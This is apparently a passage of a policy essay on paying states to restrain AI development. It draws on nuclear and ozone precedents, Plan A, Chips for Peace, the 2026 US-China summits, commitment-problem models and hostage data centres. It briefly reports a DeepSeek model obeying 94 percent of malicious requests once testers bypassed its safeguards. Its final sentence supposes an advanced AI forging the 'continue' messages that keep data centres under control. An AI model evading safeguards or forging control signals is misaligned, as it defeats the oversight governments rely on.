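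American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. A bomb was worth as much to Iran as before, but Iran's opponents had much more time to respond. In Gan's equations, extending the response time from three months to twelve cuts the monitoring needed for deterrence by three-quarters.

The other side paid after Iran had done its first share of the work. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had reduced its stocks and removed the centrifuges, and most nuclear-related sanctions ended. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets and could sell more oil. But many foreign banks still avoided business with Iran because other American sanctions remained, so the benefit was smaller than Iran's government had led its people to expect.

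The negotiators had also found a way around the veto that troubled Baruch. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single dissatisfied power could restore the sanctions and Iran's friends could not block them.

Iran had no comparable protection against a payer that broke its word. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. He restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran complied for about another year and then exceeded the limits step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions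 returned that September after Britain, France and Germany moved to restore them.

While both sides kept the nuclear agreement with Iran, Iran did nearly everything the agreement's supporters could have asked, but the agreement lasted less than three years after the sanctions ended. Bell and colleagues (2023, *The Washington Quarterly*) attribute the long success of American non-proliferation policy partly to a domestic consensus that made American promises credible. The deals with North Korea and Iran both lacked that consensus. In each case, the president who approved the deal did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and a successor from the other party abandoned it.

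### Paying the world to save the ozone layer

The most successful payments for restraint concerned the ozone layer, not weapons. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. Rich countries had caused most of the damage. China and India, where few people yet owned a refrigerator, were unwilling to make cooling more expensive to repair it.

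In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for compliance in poorer ones. Poorer countries have half the seats on its executive committee. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both joined within two years. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

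The fund pays incremental costs, the difference between what a factory spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. If new equipment costs a refrigerator maker $1 million but will save it $300,000 in materials, the grant is $700,000. Countries typically receive the money in stages as they meet their targets, and can lose part of a later payment if they miss a target. The factory goes on making refrigerators, so the fund doesn't have to match the whole industry's profits.

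The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed outside it by limiting their trade with members. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, stopped selling to them in 1993, and restricted imports of products containing the chemicals. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gave these trade limits much of the credit for the protocol's success. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

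The members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 percent of the main ozone-destroying substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though the protocol's fund had paid China to close its CFC industry. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

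The cheats had gone undetected for about six years but gained only a cheaper way to make foam. The damage also accumulated slowly enough for governments to stop it. In Gan's game, by contrast, a follower that breaks a pause after two years needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

### Where AI is different

Four conditions largely separate the payments that lasted from those that didn't.

| Bargain | Prize given up | Detection | Alternative offered | Protection against enemies |
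|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | Good for declared sites, weaker for hidden ones | Reactors with imported fuel | Strong for allies of a superpower |
| North Korea | Nuclear weapons | Good for plutonium, poor for enrichment | Two reactors, never finished | American assurances that it did not trust |
| Iran | The ability to build a bomb quickly | Good while the deal lasted | Limited enrichment and trade | None from the payers |
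| Multilateral Fund | Cheaper chemicals | Measurable in the air, but slow | Substitutes that did the same job | Not needed |

The prize in AI is probably much larger than in these earlier cases. The reactors promised to North Korea would have cost about $4.6 billion, slightly more than the Multilateral Fund had approved after three decades. Either would be about 0.2 percent of the $2 trillion valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus. A first nuclear weapon also gives a country much of the protection nuclear weapons can provide, whereas a lead in AI could keep growing if the AI does research. The fund's method could still work for part of the cost of restraint. A company that depends on releasing stronger models each year might accept payment for changing its plans, as a refrigerator maker did, but a government that wants strategic control would not.

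Violations of AI limits get harder to detect over time. For nuclear material, the IAEA regards 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a significant amount, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The physics behind those figures is fixed, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls as developers find more efficient methods. A limit that inspectors could enforce this year might therefore be too loose two years later.

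*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes that the data centres and chips that could be used to break a treaty can also train and run AI that the treaty allows. The agreements with North Korea and Iran at least relied on inspectors from an existing agency, but AI has no such agency, and a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

A model held below the frontier can only partly replace one at the frontier. The substitutes for CFCs cooled food as well as CFCs had, but a held model by definition does less than the forbidden one, and the shortfall matters most for medicine and strategic control. Trade limits on countries outside the agreement might help make up for this, since chip production is concentrated in a few countries, although a country with its own chip industry would have less to fear from them.

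Security guarantees are the hardest condition to reproduce. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could go without nuclear weapons partly because they could rely on those of the United States. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi. Miller (2024) lists Libya with Iran, Iraq and Ukraine as cases that have made the United States a less trusted partner in such bargains.

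With AI, the countries that most need reassurance are the United States and China, and no stronger power can protect either from the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They then gave other countries benefits for forgoing weapons that the superpowers already had. Several proposals for AI borrow that model, but rewarding smaller countries for staying behind would not affect the race between the United States and China. The closest precedent for a payment between superpowers came after the Cold War, when the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, but by then Russia was short of money and had stopped racing.

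## Proposed bargains between states over AI

States could trade the benefits of AI for restraint in two main ways. A leading coalition could reward other countries for giving up frontier development while its own members carried on, much as the nuclear powers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Or rivals at the frontier could all restrain their own development and share what their AI produces. The best-known proposals of 2024 were of the first kind.

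### Rewards for giving up the frontier

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, an offer Amodei compared to Atoms for Peace. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too would do better to stop competing and take the benefits.

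Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a bargain of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States and its allies would build superintelligence, share its peaceful uses with other countries, including some that are not democracies, and promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence. He argues that Chinese leaders would then have no better option, and that a promise not to interfere in their affairs might dissuade them from a last attempt at sabotage.

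Waiting until then would reduce the side payment needed, because a follower with little chance of winning will accept much less to stop racing. But by then both countries would already have taken most of the risks of a race.

An early promise to share benefits could make the race safer. A rival that expected to live well after losing would feel less enmity, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving a rival's enmity can let the leader double its safety. But both proposals also involve overwhelming military superiority, which gives a rival more reason to fear losing.

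*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose member states would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and working together to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would make it hard for countries to stay outside the agreement. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

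The threat depends on the coalition's strong control of chips. O'Keefe noted that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Most countries could not replace these suppliers if the coalition cut off their access.

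Recipients would help design the benefits, which could include cheap access to models, support for adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power and cash. O'Keefe warned that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Providing API access and rented computing power instead would reduce that risk.

Chips for Peace would require little restraint from its leading members. Their companies could build stronger models as fast as the safety standards allowed, and O'Keefe acknowledged that governments might regulate national champions leniently. The duty to stay out of frontier development would fall mostly on outsiders. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, and noted that China was trying to build its own chip industry.

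China's chip industry is still small. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But Chinese companies smuggle American chips and rent them in other countries. In one case, federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. A threat to withhold chips therefore still has force, but less than the production figures suggest.

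### Pax Silica

The American government has built part of such a coalition. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a framework for cooperation on chips, the minerals and energy needed to make and run them, and AI data centres. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain were among the first countries to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

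Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration hope for investment and a dependable place in the American supply chain, and they agree to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. They make no commitment to limit the size of their training runs or to stay out of frontier development. Pax Silica therefore resembles the third commitment of Chips for Peace, which is to keep technology from outsiders, but includes little of the other two.

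In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. These requirements make it harder for the chips to reach China, but they don't stop the buyers from using the chips to build more capable AI. If the United States wanted to make such sales conditional on limits on AI training, it could use the existing licences and reporting rules.

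### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for rivals to restrain AI development together is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* is a story about the years to 2040. It recommends the deal in the story and presents the deal's effects on the world as actual predictions.

In the story, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's launch post. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. In the early 2030s they let AI improve under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of top human geniuses, and superintelligence arrives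 in 2040.

| Party | What it gives up | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its lead and the secrecy of its companies' research | Assurance that China is not racing ahead, and rapid growth |
| China | Its secrecy and the chance to overtake | American research, time for its companies to catch up, an equal ceiling, and rapid growth |
| Other states | Frontier development outside the rules | Data centres on their territory, use of the models, and a share of the wealth |

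Open research is the most unusual part of the payment. Companies would publish how they train their models, so dozens of firms around the world would catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, China would keep what its engineers had learned and start the new race much closer to the United States.

Control of chips is supposed to make up for this. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's model gives a similar result. A country with four times as many chips does research twice as fast in the model, so a project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would work at about 12 percent of full speed and need about eight years to make a year's worth of progress. That would be a far longer response window than any in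 Gan's examples, but it depends on inspectors finding nearly every chip and on methods not improving so much that a few chips are enough.

Held models lose value as a reward once others can match them. The rising ceiling also deals with this weakness, because under Plan A complying countries would get stronger models every year until the long pause. The plan would also make the public models bad at AI research, according to a passage that the blogger 1a3orn quotes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Recipients could then use them in hospitals and factories while getting less help towards a breakout.

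### How much growth the slow path offers

Under Plan A, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a scenario footnote that a reader quoted beneath the launch post. That averages 70 percent a year. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argued that output might double every year during the slowdown, which would be a thousandfold increase if sustained for a decade.

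Citizens would get part of this directly. Astral Codex Ten describes a dividend, tied to the amount of computing power, that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A payment of that size might give voters a strong interest in keeping the agreement. Neither the North Korean nor the Iranian deal gave American voters such an interest.

The appeal of restraint depends largely on the growth forecast. Suppose a country with logarithmic utility would become 200 times as rich under the deal. If it raced, it would become 2,000 times as rich by winning and stay as it was by losing. Racing would then be the better choice only if its chance of winning was above 70 percent. If the deal made it just ten times as rich, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. A government that doubts the forecast will therefore find the deal much less attractive.

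Growth could also make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that the plan would add "dry tinder". It would let companies install huge numbers of chips but forbid them to use those chips for the most dangerous research. If the agreement failed, companies could quickly switch the chips to that research. The article suggests a version that limits the chips themselves, which would also be easier to enforce. But fewer chips would mean slower growth, and so a smaller reward for staying in the agreement.

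The danger is serious because even the deal's authors doubt that it would last. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### What Washington would have to accept

Friedman argued that the United States would refuse the terms most likely to attract China. Those terms would give China access to American methods, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. But if the United States kept its lead, China would see the agreement as a way of holding it back. Friedman wrote that inspectors' ability to check whether both sides keep a bargain does not make its terms acceptable.

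Whether any agreement could suit both countries depends on how dangerous they think a race would be. In Gan's game, an agreement gives each country half of the control over AI and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that expects to win most of the control by racing must weigh that share against the added danger. The table shows how large the share must be for racing to be better than agreeing, where Z is the value of full control and survival is worth 1.

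| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Racing is better at Z = 4 if the expected share exceeds | Racing is better at Z = 40 if the expected share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | 79% |
| 20% | 78% | 58% |
| 10% | 67% | 52% |

An American president who put the risk at 40 percent and valued control at 4 would accept parity even if the United States was certain to win. A president who thought a race was no more dangerous than an agreement, and valued control at 40, would refuse parity even if the United States had only a small advantage. Friedman's objection therefore applies strongly to today's governments, but it would weaken if officials became much more afraid of AI.

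The AI Futures Project expects that to happen. In its scenario, a series of alarming new models convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. But the American response is the least tested part of the scenario. Alexander explained that the writers assumed the United States would act wisely and tried to make only the other countries behave believably. Friedman doubted that fear would be enough even if the United States acted wisely, since Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled. An American president would also need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies.

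In May 2026, Anthropic recommended the opposite of Plan A. It wanted the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It said they should close the gaps in chip controls and stop Chinese companies from using the answers of American models to train their own. Plan A would give Chinese companies full, legal access to the technology that Anthropic wants to stop them from taking. Anthropic's main concern was that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for repression, hacking and military power.

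Anthropic also argued that when two countries are nearly level in AI, their companies feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and their governments are less willing to regulate. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic concluded that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States had a large lead.

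Gan's model partly supports this argument, because a larger lead gives inspectors more time to find a breakout. But a larger lead also raises the share of control that the United States expects from racing, and the table shows that this makes it less willing to stop. Stafford and Trager similarly found that leaders refused to share once the gap was too wide.

The AI Futures Project predicts that the winner of the race will not be far ahead and will not slow down alone. It also warns that success would leave a tiny group in control of the world's only superintelligences. Anthropic's recommendation favours Anthropic, since the American lead belongs largely to it and its domestic rivals, but that does not make its evidence about Chinese companies wrong.

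### Whether Beijing needs a deal

The case for Chinese participation depends on China being behind. Alexander argued that an enforced tie would be an improvement for a country that expected to lose. 1a3orn replied that China may not expect to lose. The United States had a lead of perhaps eight months in AI models in mid-2026, but China was ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, rare earths and much else. Chinese leaders would have to believe that the gap would not close, that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that this would matter soon enough to justify one of the most intrusive agreements ever made.

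One of Plan A's authors accepted much of this in a reply beneath the article. China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, or if it failed to see that a short gap could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to, because the country that is falling behind gains more from a tie.

This reply is right that two countries that each expect half of the control can accept an equal split more easily than a leader and a laggard can, but it leaves out the problem of enforcing the agreement. In Gan's game, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up too quickly for the inspectors that the two countries would fund. Plan A's strict control of chips would have to compensate for this weakness in enforcement.

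Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, reached a different conclusion from the same starting point. Salib argued that China will not agree to slow down if this leaves it permanently second, so the United States should seek a deal that binds both countries and be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get it. The threat would only have to make racing somewhat worse for China than a deal it already found tolerable, even if the harm threatened was smaller than the value of winning. But the threat might also strengthen those in Beijing who think China should never depend on Americans for anything important.

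Plan A offers smaller states generous terms, although Alexander thought their participation was not strictly necessary because they could do little with AI on their own. Friedman disagreed. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply and would want security guarantees, exemptions and profits before letting two larger countries manage it. For these states, the data centres and wealth shares may be the opening offer in a hard negotiation.

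### Settling disputes

Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring chips, but not for deciding what companies may do with them. 1a3orn quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi agrees. 1a3orn objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. A rule for settling such disputes would be hard to write, because any method of breaking ties would tend to favour one side.

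The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author added that open research and a credible deterrent would improve on the present even without a procedure. 1a3orn answered that governments would hesitate to sign without one.

Under the deterrent of "mutually assured compute destruction", each country can destroy the other's AI data centres if it is willing to lose its own. Friedman describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them. This arrangement makes the benefits of Plan A conditional. A country would ordinarily keep the models it holds and the income from them after a breakout, but here it would lose both, and the loss would grow as its economy came to depend on them.

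The same hostages could cause trouble in an unrelated dispute. 1a3orn imagined that China, if it depended less on AI chips than the United States did, might destroy both countries' data centres to gain an advantage. A government could also act on a false alarm, because experts might disagree for weeks about whether a rival had begun a dangerous training run, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman added that a country expecting an attack might strike first. Graduated penalties, starting with a brief suspension of some services, would be less frightening and probably more believable, since neither side would have to wreck its own economy over a small violation.

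The monitoring may also make the reward less attractive. 1a3orn pointed out that governments could read most of what people and companies typed into AI systems, because only a small part of the world's computing power would run with a firm promise not to keep their data. The author replied that Plan A would still work if the private share were much larger. Negotiators should probably agree to a larger share, because a company that fears for its trade secrets will not value access to a model much.

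### A treaty with little to offer except safety

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that brought superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. People could keep using existing AI that the parties considered safe.

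The parties would get protection from superintelligence, including a rival's, and would keep the income from today's models. They would not get Plan A's rising ceiling or 200-fold growth. The draft accepts that the world would forgo some useful AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its lead. A party that later cheated would have far less knowledge to draw on than under Plan A, because the most dangerous research would stop instead of becoming public.

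Governments that agree with MIRI about the danger need no further payment to comply. If a breakout carried a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, even a country that valued control at 40 in Gan's game would get only 3.3 from breaking out, compared with 18.7 from complying. If the same country put the risk at 20 percent, it would expect 32 from breaking out, and the draft treaty would offer it little to offset that gain. The treaty therefore depends on persuading governments that the danger is real, while Plan A might also win over some that are unsure.

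### The summits of 2026

When American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to lift the export controls on chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie also discusses the trade that these aims suggest, "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax those controls in return for action on safety.

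So far the United States has allowed chip sales to China for reasons other than securing restraint in AI development. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that the president had said China could buy certain chips, according to Fudan University. Selling chips for cash gives the buyer no reason to slow its AI development, and the extra chips will help it speed up.

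Before Trump and Xi met again in September, few observers expected them to agree on a slowdown. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, pointed out that the two countries did not yet agree on which risks were most serious. Singer also warned against settling for only the rules they could agree on immediately, because the technology might soon make those rules obsolete.

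At the September summit, the US and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. The channel does not restrict either country's research, but it could help a future agreement by letting one government ask about a suspicious event before assuming the worst.

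Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

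Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. Both could keep the promise while building much stronger AI, since it governs only how armies use a model.

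Public accounts of the September and November meetings include no transfer in return for slower AI development, though officials may have discussed one in private. The leaders exchanged other concessions in Shenzhen, including roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products, and agreed to extend a trade truce due to expire in January. The two governments can therefore still exchange benefits worth billions of dollars, though the possible value of leading in AI is far greater.

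The United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as BigGo Finance reported. Loosening those limits would be a valuable concession, but renting China time on chips in audited data centres outside the country would be safer and easy to withdraw. Chinese negotiators would probably want their own concession to be equally easy to withdraw, such as a steady supply of rare earths that they could cut off if the Americans resumed the AI race.

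## Whether the promised benefits would be delivered

If the United States broke an AI agreement, China could retaliate by cutting off rare earth exports, but this threat would work only while the United States needed them. A country with far more advanced AI might find substitutes or take them by force. The same doubt applies to any payment due after one party has pulled ahead, such as a share of its profits or years of access to its models. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break its promise.

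### Why a fair offer can fail

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used the commitment problem to explain why two states might fight a war that leaves both worse off than a deal would. Suppose one state is growing stronger. Its rival would accept a fair division of whatever they dispute if the division were sure to last. But the rising state will be able to demand more later, and no court can enforce the deal, so the rival may attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. This can happen even if the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is greedy. The rival fears having to accept a bad peace later, even if nobody would ever attack it.

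Repeated dealings often keep people honest, because a cheat loses future business. This stops working when cheating leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If one of them wrongly trusts the other, he is killed and cannot retaliate.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, described the general form of the problem, in which two sides divide a new unit of benefit in each period. Suppose countries A and B have equal chances in an AI race, and both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit today (the discount factor). The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If B races now, it has a 50 percent chance of taking everything from then on, and the race costs it 0.1 a period. Racing is therefore worth

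(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.0

A offers to pay B to stand aside while A builds a stronger system alone. The most A can give B today is the whole of today's unit. From the next period, A will be able to win any race for certain at a cost of 0.1 a period, so B cannot hold out for a share of more than 0.1. Accepting the offer is worth

1 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.9

No payment A can make today is enough. B will accept only if it can count on a future share, s, of at least a third, so that 1 + 9s is at least 4.

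A would promise B today's unit and a third of every later one, because A would then keep 6 for itself, compared with 4 from a race. But in the next period, keeping the promise will be worth 6.67 to A, and cutting B's share to 0.1 will be worth 9. B can foresee this, so it races, and the two countries get 8 between them instead of 10.

Powell showed that such bargains break down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides gain by agreeing. If M is what a country can secure by racing, the condition is

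0.9 × M(A, next period) − M(A, now) > 10 − [M(A, now) + M(B, now)]

Here the left side is 0.9 × 9 − 4, or 4.1, and the right side is only 2.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose A needs four periods to become dominant, and B's chance of winning a race falls steadily from 50 percent to zero over that time. A can then give B the whole unit in each of those periods and a share of 0.1 after that. This is worth 4.1 to B, just enough to keep it out of the race, and leaves 5.9 for A. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found some support for the general point in a laboratory game, where declining players started fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller. However, a leader whose AI had begun to automate AI research might become dominant in fewer than four periods, and few governments would give a rival the whole unit for even one period.

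### What a winner would mind losing

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) applied this reasoning to a United States on its way to a decisive strategic advantage. By "restraint" they mean that a dominant United States would choose not to threaten other countries' survival, not that it would slow AI development. They hoped that a believable promise to do so could dissuade adversaries from starting a war to prevent American dominance.

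A winner would have to do much less to keep a promise to leave others alone than to keep a promise to pay them. Even so, Patell and Guest found that this promise is hard to make believable if everyone is certain that the United States will become dominant.

One obstacle is the "power-shift problem". A penalty must still deter the United States after it has acquired powerful AI, and a sum that is very large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. In the example, A gains 2.33 units by breaking its promise, so the threat of losing 2.5 would deter it. If AI makes every later unit ten times as large, A gains 23.3 by breaking the promise, and the same penalty offsets only about a tenth of the gain.

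Growth also makes A's payment today less persuasive. If later units are ten times as large, racing is worth 36.4 to B, and giving B all of today's unit would cover less than 3 percent of that. The future share that B needs rises from 33 to 39 percent. This assumes that B values every unit equally. A country with rapidly diminishing returns to wealth would accept a smaller share, but it would still need reason to expect to be paid.

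The other obstacle, the type-shift problem, is that intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive leader, or the same leader may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculated that an adversary will refrain from a preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer at the mercy of an aggressive winner. If the second harm is ten times the first, the limit is 10 percent. American support for the nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran did not survive changes of political control at home, even though neither change came with the temptation of overwhelming power.

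### Pledges, gestures and instalments

The easiest way to make a promise of benefits more credible is to make it publicly. A government that breaks a public pledge will suffer some embarrassment and may find other countries less willing to deal with it. Enforcement therefore depends on voters and foreign governments. Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments can punish a government that breaks its pledge only if it still needs something from them.

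Reputation could still motivate a dominant country to share. It might prefer to be admired rather than feared, and sharing a little of a vast fortune would be an inexpensive way to achieve that. This gives B in the example a reason to hope for generosity, but B needs confidence that it will receive a third of everything.

Domestic law can make a pledge slower to break. Patell and Guest suggested strengthening Congress's control over the use of force, including covert action, so that a president could not act alone to exploit an AI advantage. Congress could also write payments to other countries into law, though a later Congress could repeal them. Companies can make more credible pledges than states because courts can enforce a windfall clause, provided that the winning company has not become more powerful than the government behind the courts.

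Patell and Guest explain why a country also cannot prove its good faith by spending money that it can never recover. An aggressive country gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it also gets the chance to dominate everyone else. Suppose that dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive country and nothing to a peaceful one, and that each would lose 2 in the war. A peaceful country would spend at most 2 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 12, so it could imitate any gesture the peaceful country was willing to make. A generous signing payment is equally poor evidence of what the payer will do later, although the recipient keeps the money.

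If benefits are paid in instalments, the recipient can resume AI development when a payment fails to arrive. But the threat to resume weakens as the leader gets further ahead, as in Stafford and Trager's model, and both sides can foresee this.

Patell and Guest also discuss "installment costs", which are future expenses that a country bears whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. These give a winner no reason to keep its word, because it pays the same amount either way.

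### Deposits and hostages

The leader can place assets in escrow with an independent third party, and it loses this deposit if it breaks the agreement. Patell and Guest considered this one of the more promising kinds of costly signal, because it does not depend on what anyone thinks of the leader. In their model, a deposit worth at least as much as dominance deters even an aggressive country.

The third party has to decide when to return the deposit. If it does so on a fixed date, the leader can break its promise the next day. In the example, A has to keep at least 2.33 units at stake permanently, because it will always be tempted to cut B's share. Returning the deposit some years after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI would be easier to accept, and would give the other countries time to catch up or negotiate a more lasting settlement.

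Setting the size of the deposit is just as difficult. A government could hardly persuade its voters to hand over most of the national wealth, and anything less might look small after a few years of AI-driven growth. Patell and Guest suggested increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. Increasing the deposit deals with the problem more directly, but the leader would have to keep adding to it while becoming harder to compel.

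A powerful winner might also take its deposit back by force. The third party could threaten to destroy the assets as soon as it saw a violation, so the winner would have to overpower the third party and its rival at the same time. That is harder than overpowering the rival alone, but a country with a decisive advantage might manage it. The deposit described earlier, which lets a leader pay a follower late, is also reliable only while the third party can resist the leader.

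Escrowed model weights may be safer than escrowed money. A third party could hold a copy of the model and release it to the recipient if the leader cut off access, and the leader could not easily take it back. The recipient would be assured of the medicine and software that this model could provide, but not of a share in the output of stronger models. The arrangement would also give the recipient a motive to provoke a dispute, since the weights would help it prepare a breakout.

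Chips are a more useful deposit than money because the leader can keep using them. Patell and Guest proposed that the United States house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and operate them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitments. The deposit would never have to be returned, and it would become more valuable as the United States came to depend more on AI.

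Plan A's hostage data centres take this idea furthest. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a safeguard in addition to the threat to destroy the data centres. American chips in Mongolia would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips in Canada would need the same messages from the United States. Each country could therefore enforce the arrangement by withholding its messages, which would stop its rival's chips without a missile strike.

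These hostages deal with the power-shift problem better than money does, because the winner's power comes from them. A country that became dominant by using chips in Mongolia would lose much of its strength if they were switched off. But the threat has to come early enough. If the leader's AI had already designed new weapons, or helped to build a hidden chip factory at home, China could switch off every chip in Mongolia and still be unable to defend itself against the leader. An advanced AI might also find a way to forge the messages.

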